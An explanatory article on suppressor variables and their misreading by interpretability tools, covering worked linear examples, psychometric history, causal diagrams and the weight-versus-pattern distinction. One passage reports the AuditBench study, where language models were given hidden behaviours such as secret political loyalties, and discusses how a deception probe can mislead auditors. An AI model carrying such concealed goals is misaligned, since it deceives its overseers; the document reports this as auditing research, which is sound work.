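# Can Interpretability Tools Tell Noise-Cancelling Features from Features That Carry the Target?

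## How a feature unrelated to the target earns a weight

A suppressor variable is an input to a statistical model that improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another input, even though it has no association with the quantity the model predicts. Psychometricians, who study mental tests, named such variables in the 1940s. They have since become important in interpretability, the branch of machine-learning research that studies how trained models arrive at their outputs. Many interpretability tools assign a number to each part of a model, such as a weight, a score or a measured effect. A suppressor can receive a large number despite carrying no information about what the model predicts, but people tend to read a large number as a sign that the part does carry such information.

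The smallest case needs two inputs, or features. Let z be the target, the quantity to predict, and let n be noise that has nothing to do with z. The features are

x1 = z + n
x2 = n

Feature x1 alone predicts z imperfectly, and feature x2 alone doesn't predict it at all, but x1 − x2 equals z exactly. A linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, therefore does best with a weight of 1 on x1 and −1 on x2.

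Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) illustrate this with brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. One channel picks up the brain signal of interest together with a much stronger heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the brain signal, with weights of equal size on both channels. A surgeon who read those weights as a map of where the signal originates would put half of it in the wrong place. They explain that the weights of a linear model both amplify the signal and suppress everything else, and nobody can tell from a single weight which of these it is doing. In their example, two nonzero weights establish only that at least one of the channels contains the signal.

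Suppressors also occur in ordinary data. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Baseline blood pressure shifts with age, so a good model has to adjust each reading for the patient's age. It therefore gives age a weight, even though old and young patients get the disease equally often.

### The running example

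Noise rarely shows up twice in identical copies. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, study a more general model in which the noise in one feature only partly matches the noise in the other. One setting of that model will serve as the running example:

- The target z is +1 or −1, with equal odds.
- Feature x1 is z plus Gaussian (bell-curve) noise n1 with a standard deviation of 1.
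- Feature x2 is Gaussian noise n2 alone, with a standard deviation of 0.5.
- The correlation between n1 and n2 is 0.8.

Feature x1 carries the target, with an average of +1 in one class and −1 in the other. Feature x2 is the suppressor, and its values follow the same bell curve in both classes.

With x1 alone, the best guess is its sign. This guess is wrong when the noise is opposite in sign to z and larger in size, which requires noise of more than one standard deviation in that direction. That happens 15.9% of the time, so accuracy is 84.1%. With x2 alone, accuracy is 50%, no better than chance.

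Now combine them, as x1 − k·x2 for some number k. Since x2 contains no trace of z, the choice of k leaves the signal untouched:

x1 − k·x2 = z + (n1 − k·n2)

The best k is simply the one that makes the leftover noise smallest. The covariance of the two noises is 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the variance of n2 is 0.25, so the leftover noise has variance

1 − 0.8k + 0.25k²

This variance is smallest at k = 1.6, where it equals 0.36, so the standard deviation is 0.6. A mistake now requires leftover noise of at least 1/0.6 = 1.67 standard deviations in the wrong direction, which raises accuracy to 95.2%. Subtracting x2 one for one, as in the smallest case, would give only 93.2%. The best linear rule is therefore the sign of x1 − 1.6·x2, in which x2, the feature that looks useless, has the larger weight in absolute value.

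Wilming and colleagues derive the same rule from the covariance matrix of the noise and show that no other rule, linear or nonlinear, makes fewer errors in this model. A model that left out x2 would make more errors, so the weight on x2 is not a result of poor training. In their general formula, the weight on x2 divided by the weight on x1 is −c·s1/s2, where c is the correlation between the noises and s1 and s2 are their standard deviations. This ratio depends only on the noise, not on the target.

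The sign of a weight also doesn't show whether a feature carries the target or only cancels noise. If the two noises correlate negatively, the model has to add x2 to cancel the noise, so x2 gets a positive weight. In one such example from their neuroimaging paper, Haufe and colleagues found that the class label had a correlation of 0.83 with one channel and 0.04 with the other. The best linear classifier reached 0.92 by giving the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one.

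The weight of 1.6 depends partly on the choice of units. Feature x2 varies over a narrow range, so it needs a large multiplier to cancel anything. If both features are rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, the weights become about 1.41 for x1 and −0.8 for x2. Rescaling therefore ranks x1 first in this example, but the suppressor still has more than half the weight of the feature that carries the target, and its weight alone doesn't reveal that it is noise.

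The rule's output is z plus leftover noise. The covariance of that noise with x2 is 0.4 − 1.6 × 0.25 = 0, so the output is uncorrelated with x2 across the data. (A feature's covariance with the model's output is called its pattern, which can be interpreted instead of its weight.) Yet raising x2 by 1 while holding x1 fixed lowers the output by 1.6. Whether the model "uses" x2 therefore depends on whether the word refers to the covariance or to the effect of changing x2 alone. Haufe and colleagues, writing on explainable AI, take such examples as a reason to doubt that saying a model "uses" a feature has a clear meaning.

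### Colliders and confounders

A causal diagram, which has an arrow from each cause to its effect, helps to show where the useful information in x2 comes from. The smallest case has two arrows, from z to x1 and from x2 to x1, and none between z and x2. This makes x1 a collider, a variable with two arrows pointing into it. The running example has the same shape if one treats the noise in x1 as 1.6·x2 plus some unrelated noise. If a hidden source instead adds noise to both features, the diagram gains a node, but x1 still has arrows from both the target and the noise source.

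Two independent causes of a collider become informative about each other once the collider's value is known. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) illustrates this with a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. In the paper's simplified model, the glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. Fifteen percent of patients have diabetes, whatever they eat. Suppose the reading is 133. If the patient ate 30 grams of carbohydrate, the expected reading would be 97 for a healthy person and 137 for a diabetic, so diabetes is about 99% likely. If the patient ate 110 grams, the expected readings would be 129 and 169, and the chance of diabetes drops to about 3 in 10,000 because breakfast explains the high reading. A model that learns from such data will put a negative weight on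 carbohydrates, and a careless reader may conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

Statisticians distinguish marginal association, which is dependence between a feature and the target when all other features are ignored, from conditional association, which is dependence that remains or appears once the other features are known. Carbohydrate intake has a conditional association with diabetes but no marginal one, and the same is true of x2 and z. If we know only that x1 is 0.5 in the running example, the probability that z is +1 is 73%. If x2 is also 0.5, the noise in x1 was probably positive, and the probability falls to 16%. If x2 is −0.5 instead, the probability rises to 99.9%. Without x1, the probability would be 50% for either value of x2.

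A suppressor is easy to mistake for a confounder, a variable that influences both the target and another feature. The diagram for a confounder has an arrow from x2 to z as well as one from x2 to x1, so x2, unlike a suppressor, is associated with the target. Wilming and colleagues give the example of watermarks in image classification. If a watermark appears mostly on pictures of one class, a model can score well by relying on it, which researchers call shortcut learning, but the model may then fail on pictures without the watermark.

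But a watermark can also be a suppressor, for example if it appears equally often in every class and brightens part of the picture, so that the model has to correct for the brightening. *Feature salience* (2026) points out that such a watermark could receive a high importance score without any shortcut learning, and that a model trained to remove unwanted variation does not necessarily get worse on data where the suppressor is absent. In the running example, accuracy stays at 95.2% if the noise shared by the two features disappears from both, since the rule was removing that noise anyway, but it drops to 84.1% if x2 goes blank while x1 keeps its noise.

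An engineer who finds a confounder may want to stop the model relying on it, but removing a suppressor only makes the model noisier. In principle, training a model on the suspect feature alone can tell the two apart, because a confounder will predict the target better than chance and a suppressor like x2 will not. The distinction is less clear in practice because, as Wilming and colleagues acknowledge, real suppressors are seldom perfectly uncorrelated with the target.

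### The tools

So far the features have been columns in a table of data. In a neural network, the inputs pass through many layers of computation, and the numbers each layer produces are its activations. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use "feature" for a structure in these activations, such as a direction, that predicts the presence of some concept and has a causal effect on behaviour related to it. Both x1 and x2 could be features in this sense. A direction that tracks noise is a feature of the noise, and it is a mistake to label it z because it has a weight in a prediction of z.

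Several kinds of tool could lead to that mistake. One is an attribution method, which gives each input feature a score for its part in a model's output. Barez and colleagues note that such scores identify the inputs that matter to a prediction but do not reveal how the model processes them. A score for x2 would therefore not show whether the model uses it to cancel noise or as a source of information about the target.

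A linear probe is a linear model trained to predict some property from a network's activations, such as whether a sentence is true. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) gives the usual reading, that an accurate probe means the information is linearly accessible in the activations. This applies to the activations taken together, but a particular activation can get a weight without carrying the information, because the probe, like the linear model above, will cancel noise whenever that helps.

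With other tools, researchers study the computation itself. A circuit is a set of components or features in the network's computational graph, along with the connections between them, that together contribute to some behaviour. To test whether a component belongs to a circuit, researchers often use activation patching, in which they replace an internal activation with its value from another run and measure the change in the output. *Through the Bottleneck* describes the classic version, in which they corrupt the input, restore a single clean activation and measure how much of the original output returns. This gives evidence of causation, which a correlation or a probe's accuracy does not. But it shows only that a component affects the model's output, and x2 affects the output too.

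Safety auditors can use all of these tools to examine a model for dangerous, deceptive or unfair behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, and tested how well an AI investigator could uncover them with various tools, including some that read or alter activations. Suppose an auditor trains a probe to detect deception. One activation rises with both deception and the topic of conversation, and another rises with the topic alone. The probe will subtract the second activation to cancel the topic's effect on the first. An auditor who assumes that every activation with a large weight represents deception may then report two such activations when there is only one.

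To distinguish x1, which carries the target, from x2, which only cancels noise, a tool must give them different kinds of readings. Correlation with the target does this, at 0.71 for x1 and zero for x2. The weights are 1 for x1 and −1.6 for x2, so both are clearly nonzero, and the noise-cancelling feature has the larger weight in magnitude. It remains to be seen whether attribution scores, probe directions and patching effects distinguish the two features.

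## What psychometrics learned about suppressor variables

The psychologists who named suppressor variables had to decide which tests to give applicants and how much each score should count. Horst (1941), in *The prediction of personal adjustment*, surveyed methods for predicting how people would fare in jobs, school and marriage, and whether they would turn to crime. In *Suppression situations in psychological research* (1991), Tzelgov and Henik credit him with discovering and naming such variables. Kim (2019), in *The Causal Structure of Suppressor Variables*, traces the idea to Mendershausen, who two years before Horst described a "clearing variate" that has no causal connection to the outcome but frees another variable from a disturbance.

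The standard example is pilot selection. Writers often date it to 1941, but Kim cites it from a 1966 work by Horst. Pilots' technical test scores predicted their navigational skill, but their verbal ability had almost no correlation with it. Adding verbal ability to the technical scores still made the prediction much better. The technical tests were on paper, so good readers could gain points that had nothing to do with flying. A negative weight on verbal ability removed those points, so of two applicants with the same technical score, the one with the lower verbal score was likely to be the better navigator.

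Two short papers from 1945 explained why this works. Paul Meehl derived the algebra, and Quinn McNemar described test scores as sums of elements, where two tests may share some elements. A suppressor shares elements with another test but none with the target.

### Weights from three correlations

If all variables have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, three correlations determine the best linear prediction from two features. Let r1 and r2 be the correlations of x1 and x2 with the target, and r12 the correlation between the two features. The weights b1 and b2, and the share R² of the target's variance that the prediction accounts for, are

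b1 = (r1 − r2·r12) / (1 − r12²)
b2 = (r2 − r1·r12) / (1 − r12²)
R² = (r1² + r2² − 2·r1·r2·r12) / (1 − r12²)

If r1 = 0.6, r2 = 0 and r12 = 0.6, feature x1 alone gives an R² of 0.36. Adding x2 gives weights of 0.6/0.64 = 0.94 for x1 and −0.36/0.64 = −0.56 for x2, and raises R² to 0.36/0.64 = 0.56. The denominator is 0.64 because x2 accounts for 36% of the variance of x1, all of it unrelated to the target, and subtracting it leaves the same signal in the remaining 64%. In the running example, where r1 is 0.71 and r12 is 0.57, R² rises from 0.50 to 0.74 in the same way.

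In *Comment by Christensen and Reply*, the statistician Ronald Christensen prefers a geometric view, in which fitting a regression means projecting the target perpendicularly onto the space that the features span. Each variable is an arrow, and the correlation between two variables is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. In the example, x1 lies 53 degrees from the target and x2 lies at a right angle to it. But the plane that contains both arrows also contains a direction only 41 degrees from the target, and the regression's prediction points in that direction.

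### Suppressors that also carry the target

Horst's suppressor had no correlation with the target. Lubin asked in 1957 whether a variable with a positive correlation could act as a suppressor too, and the answer was yes. Friedman and Wall (2005), in *Graphical Views of Suppression and Multicollinearity in Multiple Linear Regression*, report that Darlington (1968) defined a suppressor by its sign, as a variable that gets a negative weight although no feature correlates negatively with the target. Conger added a further kind in 1974. If one scores every feature so that its correlation with the target is zero or positive, the kinds are:

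- Classical suppression: one feature has no correlation with the target but correlates with the other feature, as in the example above.
- Negative suppression, or net suppression: both features correlate positively with the target, but one of them gets a negative weight.
- Reciprocal suppression, or cooperative suppression: both features correlate positively with the target and negatively with each other, so that each gets a weight larger than its own correlation with the target.

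Friedman and Wall compare them by fixing each feature's correlation with the target and varying the correlation between the features. The table shows this for r1 = 0.4 and r2 = 0.2.

| r12 | Weight on x1 | Weight on x2 | R² | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.27 | Reciprocal suppression |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | None |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.17 | None (redundancy) |
| 0.6 | 0.44 | −0.06 | 0.16 | Negative suppression |
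| 0.9 | 1.16 | −0.84 | 0.29 | Negative suppression |

At r12 = 0.3 the features partly repeat each other, and both weights shrink, as most analysts expect. The weight on x2 changes sign when r12 passes r2/r1, which is 0.5 here. This happens because the numerator of the formula for b2 is x2's correlation with the target, 0.2, minus a term for its overlap with x1, which at r12 = 0.6 is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Feature x2 therefore both carries the target and cancels noise, and its weight depends on the difference between these contributions, so a weight near zero can result from two sizeable contributions that nearly cancel.

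Even specialists find this surprising. In *When Do Suppressor Effects Occur?*, Allison (2022) writes that he thought he knew all about suppressor effects until a lecturer in Scotland sent him a question about three correlated variables.

In *New Insights Into Two-predictor Suppression Effects*, Nazifi and Fadishei sorted 10,000 randomly generated two-feature regressions by Friedman and Wall's scheme. About 51% showed redundancy, and nearly all the rest showed some kind of suppression or enhancement (an R² larger than the sum of the two squared correlations). Only 0.38% showed classical suppression, where one feature has exactly zero correlation with the target. These shares depend on how the regressions were generated, so they are not estimates for real data, but they suggest that an exact zero correlation is a special case.

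### What should count as suppression

Conger defines a suppressor as a variable that increases the weight of another variable when it is added to the regression. This general definition covers every kind in the list. Formally, suppression occurs whenever a feature's squared standardised weight exceeds its squared correlation with the target (Shieh, 2006, *Suppression Situations in Multiple Linear Regression*).

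In the classical case, Conger's definition makes both features suppressors, so it can't be used to identify which one is the noise. Adding x2 raises the weight on x1 from 0.6 to 0.94, so x2 is a suppressor. But adding x1 moves the weight on x2 from 0 to −0.56, so x1 is a suppressor too, even though x1 carries the target.

Velicer objected in 1978 that Conger was comparing unlike quantities, since a standardised weight can exceed 1 in size and a correlation can't. He instead defined suppression using R². It occurs when adding a feature raises R² by more than the square of that feature's own correlation with the target. In the classical example, the suppressor raises R² by 0.20 even though its own correlation with the target is zero. Shieh prefers this definition, partly because it uses shares of variance and extends directly to any number of features.

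The two definitions disagree in some cases. With r1 = 0.4, r2 = 0.2 and r12 = 0.75, the weights are 0.57 and −0.23. Both are larger in absolute value than the corresponding correlations, so each feature is a suppressor by Conger's definition. But R² is 0.18, below the squared correlations' sum of 0.20, so there is no suppression by Velicer's. Shieh proves that every case that meets Velicer's condition also meets Conger's, and that with two features, suppression by Velicer's definition is always mutual.

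Tzelgov and Henik wrote of suppression situations, a term that emphasizes the whole set of variables rather than any one of them. Friedman and Wall reach a similar view from their graphs. In Nazifi and Fadishei's summary, they hold that the sign of a weight depends on all three correlations together, not just the one between the features. The same feature may be a suppressor when paired with one feature, redundant when paired with another, and useless by itself.

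### The practical record

The best-known deliberate use of a suppressor is the K scale of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire for assessing psychiatric problems. Defensive patients admit to fewer symptoms than they have, which makes their clinical scores too low. In 1946 Meehl and Starke Hathaway, one of the test's creators, presented K, a measure of this defensiveness, as a suppressor. Scorers add between 0.2 and 1 times the K score to five of the clinical scales. They add K rather than subtract it because defensiveness lowers the clinical scores, whereas verbal ability raised the technical scores.

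Later studies rarely found that the corrected scores predicted better than the uncorrected ones, and the restructured version of the test, published in 2008, omits the correction. One likely reason is that K is not pure noise. Psychologically healthy people also tend to score high on it, so the correction can make someone without symptoms appear to have them.

Even a classical suppressor improves prediction little unless it correlates strongly with the other feature. If x1 has a correlation of 0.6 with the target and x2 is a classical suppressor with r12 = 0.3, adding x2 raises R² only from 0.36 to 0.396. Adding instead a test that correlates only 0.2 with the target, and not at all with x1, would raise it to 0.40. Testers with limited budgets usually did better to look for more tests that correlate with the target.

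Gains this small are also hard to tell from chance. In any sample, adding a column of random numbers to a regression raises R² a little. With 50 people and r1 = 0.6, the average rise is 0.013. A real suppressor with r12 = 0.2 would raise R² by 0.015 in the whole population, so a tester with a sample of 50 could hardly distinguish it from the random numbers. To show that the gain is real, the tester has to apply the same weights to new people and find the rise again.

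Collinearity, a strong correlation between features, can imitate negative suppression. Suppose two tests measure nearly the same thing, correlate 0.9 with each other, and each correlate 0.4 with the target. The correct weight for each is 0.21. If the correlations with the target happen to be 0.43 and 0.37 in one sample, the weights become 0.51 and −0.09, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the second test measures something harmful. In about a third of samples of 100 people, one of the two weights will be negative.

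These problems gave suppressor effects a reputation for not replicating. In 2004, Paulhus, Robins, Trzesniewski and Tracy tried to counter this reputation with two examples from personality research. Guilt is associated with less aggression and shame with more, but people who feel one tend to feel the other. Including both in the regression strengthened guilt's negative association with aggression and shame's positive one. Self-esteem and narcissism showed the same pattern as predictors of antisocial behaviour. Both pairs are cases of reciprocal suppression, as reversing the scoring of guilt and self-esteem makes clear.

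Costello and Lilienfeld (2021), in *Social and Economic Political Ideology Consistently Operate as Mutual Suppressors*, studied three community samples totaling 1,487 people. Controlling for either social or economic ideology strengthened the other's relations with cognitive rigidity, authoritarianism, the belief that the world is dangerous, and what the researchers call lethal partisanship. So some suppressor effects do replicate. But in the successful cases each variable in the pair is itself related to the outcome, which makes them weaker evidence that testers can reliably find Horst's kind of suppressor, a variable with no relation to the target.

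Replication is also more convincing when the researcher named the suppressor in advance. Ludlow and Klein (2014) distinguish variables tested as suppressors from variables that turn out to act as suppressors in a given analysis. They tried three approaches to potential suppressors on course evaluations from one longitudinal study and got different results and interpretations from each.

More elaborate models don't remove the difficulty. *Suppressor Variables in Path Models* (Maassen and Bakker) shows that suppression is fairly likely in models with latent variables, which correct for measurement error, and that researchers usually don't foresee it. This correction increases correlations between features. For r1 = 0.4 and r2 = 0.2, an observed r12 of 0.45 is below 0.5, the boundary between redundancy and suppression. If each test has a reliability of 0.8 (the share of its variance that isn't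 measurement error), the corrected r12 is 0.56, and the weight on x2 becomes negative.

The opposite mistake is to miss suppression. Many researchers choose features by stepwise selection, in which a program adds or drops one feature at a time according to a significance test. Shieh shows that the standard versions can all fail to detect suppression. In an extreme case, of a type Hamilton described in 1987, r1 = 0.1, r2 = −0.1 and r12 = 0.98. Each feature alone accounts for 1% of the target's variance, but together they account for all of it, with weights of 5 and −5, because the target is the small difference between two nearly identical features. With 100 people, neither feature would normally pass a significance test by itself, so a program that starts with no features would stop without adding either.

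### The same correlations from different causes

Correlations alone also don't show why a feature cancels anything. Kim works out which causal diagrams could have produced the pilot example, assuming that the test scores came before the navigational skill they predict. Verbal ability correlates with the technical score. If the technical score caused navigational skill, verbal ability would correlate with that skill too, through the score. It doesn't, so the score and the skill must have a hidden common cause, presumably some underlying aptitude. The technical score is then a collider, like x1 in the smallest case, with arrows pointing to it from both the aptitude and verbal ability.

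In that diagram, the suppressor has the same position as an instrumental variable, which economists and epidemiologists use to estimate causal effects. An instrument is related to a treatment, and to the outcome only through that treatment. Psychometricians advise including suppressors in a regression, while specialists in causal inference advise against simply adding instruments to one. Kim attributes this conflict to a difference of purpose. Suppose, in the worked example, that a hidden cause produces the whole correlation of 0.6 between x1 and the target, so that changing x1 would have no effect on the target. Adding the suppressor improves the prediction, but it moves the weight on x1 from 0.6 to 0.94, further from the true effect of zero.

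Kim also ran a causal-discovery algorithm, which tests for conditional independence and keeps the causal diagrams that fit, on the three samples in which Paulhus and colleagues had studied self-esteem. In two samples, the result matched a classical suppressor, with self-esteem having no causal link to antisocial behaviour but removing irrelevant variation from narcissism. In the third, all the variables correlated with one another, and the algorithm couldn't determine the direction of any arrow. The pattern of weights had replicated, but its causal explanation was less certain.

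Other explanations fit the same arithmetic. MacKinnon, Krull and Lockwood compare them in *Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect* (2000). Mediation means that x1 affects x2, which in turn affects the target. To measure either mediation or confounding, a researcher adds x2 to the regression and records how much the weight on x1 changes. With standardised variables the change is

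r1 − b1 = r12·b2

If this quantity is positive, the weight on x1 has shrunk, and researchers may call the effect mediation or confounding. If it is negative and r1 is positive, the weight has grown, and the effect is called suppression. In the worked example, the quantity is 0.6 × (−0.56) = −0.34. The calculation is the same in every case, and MacKinnon and colleagues conclude that researchers can distinguish mediation from confounding only on conceptual grounds.

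In an old textbook-style illustration about factory workers, the same correlations as before have a different causal explanation. The target is the number of errors a worker makes, x1 is the worker's boredom and x2 is the worker's intelligence. Boredom has a correlation of 0.6 with both errors and intelligence, and intelligence has zero correlation with errors, so the weights are again 0.94 and −0.56. Suppose that intelligence directly reduces errors by 0.56, but also increases boredom, which increases errors by 0.6 × 0.94 = 0.56. The two effects cancel, leaving no correlation. Statistically, intelligence looks exactly like Horst's verbal ability, but it has a real effect on errors, which a manager would see after making the work less boring for clever employees. Kim's reasoning about the pilots assumes that such exact cancellation does not occur, as causal-discovery methods generally do.

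Sociologists have used "suppressor" mainly for cases like this. *The Logical Status of Suppressor Variables* (1973) warns social scientists that a missing relationship can be as misleading as a spurious one, because another factor may be concealing it. In that sense boredom is the suppressor, because it hides the effect of intelligence, whereas in Horst's sense the suppressor is intelligence, because it improves the prediction despite having no correlation with the outcome. Someone who reads both literatures can easily apply the word to the wrong variable.

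### Reading coefficients

Testers learned not to assume that a negative weight means a trait hurts performance. Darlington thought it "generally very difficult or impossible" to judge from what the variables measure whether such a weight is unreasonable. Verbal ability had a negative weight for pilots because of how the technical tests were written, and changing those tests could have removed the negative weight even if what pilots need to know stayed the same.

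Psychometricians also came to recommend reporting structure coefficients alongside the weights. A feature's structure coefficient is its pattern rescaled to a correlation, which equals the feature's correlation with the target divided by the square root of R². In the worked example, R² is 0.5625, so the structure coefficients are 0.6/0.75 = 0.8 for x1 and 0 for x2, while the weights are 0.94 and −0.56. A feature with a large weight and a structure coefficient of zero is a classical suppressor.

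The weights are still necessary. In Hamilton's extreme case, the structure coefficients are 0.1 and −0.1, and a tester who relied on them alone would discard two features that together predict the target perfectly. Structure coefficients also don't reveal causes. Intelligence has a structure coefficient of zero in the factory example, and verbal ability would too if its correlation with navigational skill were exactly zero.

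## Why weights and patterns disagree in linear models

Psychometricians began recommending structure coefficients after seeing how easily people misread weights. Haufe and colleagues proposed nearly the same remedy in their neuroimaging paper and explained why it works. Weights belong to a model that computes a signal from the data, while patterns belong to a model that describes how the same signal appears in the data.

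### Forward and backward models

A forward model expresses the data as a signal plus noise. With two features it has the form

x1 = a1·s + noise
x2 = a2·s + noise

where s is the signal and (a1, a2) is its pattern. Each entry of the pattern gives the strength and sign with which the signal appears in that feature. In the running example the signal is the target z, and the pattern is (1, 0), because z appears at full strength in x1 and not at all in x2.

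A backward model goes in the opposite direction and estimates the signal as a weighted sum of the features:

ŝ = w1·x1 + w2·x2

Linear classifiers and linear probes are backward models. When the signal is a known quantity, such as which picture a person is looking at, neuroscientists call the forward model an encoding model and the backward model a decoding model.

The weights need not resemble the pattern, because they also serve to cancel noise. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a classifier that detects the brain's response to a stimulus from activity recorded just before and just after the stimulus. The difference between the two recordings is the best indicator of the response, so the classifier puts a large weight on the earlier one. Someone who read the weights as a map of the response might conclude that the brain had responded before the stimulus.

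Such weights are harmless in a brain-computer interface for a paralysed patient, where only the accuracy of the output matters. They become a problem when a researcher uses them to locate the signal.

### Deriving the weights

Write w for the list of weights, a for the pattern, and w·a for their dot product, w1·a1 + w2·a2. The output of the backward model is then

ŝ = (w·a)·s + leftover noise

Doubling all the weights doubles both parts, so only their ratio matters. We can therefore fix w·a at 1 and look for the weights that leave the least noise. The variance of the leftover noise is w·(Nw), where N is the covariance matrix of the noise. In the running example N has the rows (1, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.25).

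At the minimum, no small change d in the weights can reduce the noise while leaving w·a as it was. A small change d alters the variance by about 2d·(Nw), so Nw has to be at a right angle to every d for which d·a = 0. Only multiples of a satisfy this, which gives

Nw ∝ a, and therefore w ∝ N⁻¹a

The inverse of N has the rows (2.78, −4.44) and (−4.44, 11.11). Multiplying it by the pattern (1, 0) gives its first column, (2.78, −4.44). This is 2.78 times (1, −1.6), the weights found earlier by trying different values of k.

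The suppressor's weight comes from the off-diagonal entry, −4.44. If the two noises were uncorrelated, this entry would be zero and x2 would get no weight.

Geometrically, the weights are perpendicular to the noise that the features share. The noise in x1 equals 1.6·x2 plus some unrelated noise, so the shared noise has the pattern (1.6, 1), and the dot product of the weights with that pattern is 1 × 1.6 − 1.6 × 1 = 0. Haufe and colleagues describe the weights of any good backward model as a compromise between pointing along the signal's pattern and being perpendicular to the patterns of the strongest noise.

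The weights therefore change with the noise even when the signal's pattern stays the same. If the correlation between the noises fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the best weights would become 1 and −0.8, while the signal's pattern would still be (1, 0). Haufe and colleagues report that they often see this in practice. Even between datasets from the same person and recording session, the weights can differ considerably while the patterns remain fairly stable.

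### Recovering the pattern

To get from the weights back to the pattern, multiply them by the covariance matrix of the data, D. This matrix includes the variance of the signal as well as that of the noise. Since z has a variance of 1 and appears only in x1, D has the rows (2, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.25), and the multiplication gives

x1: 2 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1.6) = 1.36
x2: 0.4 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1.6) = 0

These numbers are the covariances of the features with the model's output. The output has a variance of 1.36, of which 1 comes from z and 0.36 from leftover noise. Dividing the covariances (1.36, 0) by this variance gives (1, 0), the true pattern.

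The method works for any optimal linear model of this kind. If v is the variance of the signal, then

Dw = Nw + v·(a·w)·a

The derivation of the weights showed that Nw is a multiple of a. The other term in Dw is too, so Dw points along the pattern.

Wilming and colleagues give a different value for x1, α·s1²(1 − c²), where α rescales the weights to a total length of 1. Their formula uses the noise covariance N in place of D, so it omits the variance of the signal. Without the rescaling, it gives 0.36 instead of 1.36. The suppressor gets zero either way, so their conclusion about it still holds.

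For a model with several outputs, Haufe and colleagues prove the general formula

A = DWS⁻¹

where each column of W holds the weights for one output, each column of A holds the matching pattern, and S is the covariance matrix of the outputs. They require that the noise in the forward model be uncorrelated with the outputs, and under that condition only one set of patterns is possible. It is the same set that one would get by regressing each feature on the outputs. But a unique answer isn't necessarily a true one. The patterns describe whatever the model extracted, even if its outputs mix several real processes together.

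In ordinary least-squares regression, the weights equal D⁻¹ times the covariance of each feature with the target, so multiplying them by D leaves those covariances as the pattern. For linear discriminant analysis, a standard linear classifier, the pattern is proportional to the difference between the class averages, which is (2, 0) in the running example. An analyst could compute either without training a model. Haufe and colleagues accept that, in these cases, combining the features improves the prediction but reveals no more about where the signal is than examining them one at a time.

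The transformation is still useful when there is no known target or when training penalises large weights, because the equivalence no longer holds. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives another reason to use the model's output even when the target is known. Covariances with the target describe the task, so they would be the same for a good model and a bad one.

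### Tests on simulated and real recordings

Haufe and colleagues tested the transformation on simulated recordings from 64 channels in an 8-by-8 grid. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor appeared in the upper left and upper right, so the two overlapped in one corner. The signal made up 10% of each recording, the distractor 60% and other noise 30%.

Across 100 simulated datasets, the weights of an unpenalised logistic regression had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true signal pattern. Penalising the weights raised this to 0.65 or 0.76, depending on the penalty, while the transformed weights reached between 0.96 and 0.99 in every case. All the classifiers put large weights on the upper right corner, which contained only the distractor. Because the classifiers need these weights, they were consistent enough across datasets that they would have passed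 a significance test. Such a test therefore does not protect against mistaking them for signal.

The simulation also showed that the scaling of the pattern matters. Correlations with the class label, unlike covariances, fell sharply in the upper left corner because the distractor added variance there that was unrelated to the label. Overall, the correlations' agreement with the true pattern was 0.87. However, covariances can rank a very large artefact with a faint relation to the target above a small but clean signal.

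Nobody knows the true pattern in real data, but researchers can check an estimated pattern against physics, because electrical activity from one small area of the brain spreads across the scalp in a smooth, predictable way. Haufe and colleagues extracted five rhythms from the scalp recordings of a person resting with eyes closed, and fitted a single source in the brain to each. The correlations with what such a source would produce were 0.96 to 0.98 for the patterns and 0.27 to 0.56 for the weights. The largest weights were always at the centre of the scalp, even for rhythms that came from the back of the head.

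### When the pattern misleads

A large pattern value does not show that the model uses a feature. Suppose we add a third feature to the running example,

x3 = x1 − 1.6·x2 + fresh noise

This feature is a noisy copy of what the model already computes, so its best weight is 0 and deleting it would not change any prediction. Yet its covariance with the output is 1.36, the same as x1's. An analyst who looks only at the weights will overlook a feature that carries the target, and one who looks only at the pattern may believe that the model depends on it.

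A feature that carries no information about the target can also have a nonzero pattern value. Suppose a badly trained model ignores x2 and outputs x1. The output still contains the noise in x1, which correlates with x2, so x2 has a covariance of 0.4 with the output despite its zero weight. Haufe and colleagues warn about this effect of leftover noise and advise checking a model's accuracy on new data before interpreting its pattern. But this model would be right 84.1% of the time, which looks respectable unless one knows that 95.2% is possible.

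Penalties on large weights cause a milder form of the same problem. Ridge regression, for example, in effect adds a constant to the variance of every feature before computing the weights. With a constant of 0.5, the weights in the running example become 1 and −0.53, and the pattern becomes 1.79 and 0.27. The suppressor's weight is smaller, but its pattern value is no longer zero.

Other penalties push most of the weights to exactly zero, which people often expect to make a model easier to interpret. Haufe and colleagues point out that a model with few nonzero weights may extract a signal present in many features, and a model with many nonzero weights may extract a signal present in only one. They suggest putting such constraints on the pattern instead, if there is reason to believe the signal appears in only a few places.

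The covariance matrix also has to come from suitable data. If an analyst applied the weights 1 and −1.6 to data in which the two features were uncorrelated, the pattern would be (2, −0.4), and x2 would appear to contain the signal with its sign reversed. Haufe and colleagues, writing on explainable AI, make the broader point that the same weights would mean something entirely different if the features were independent. The weights would then combine separate pieces of evidence about the target instead of cancelling noise.

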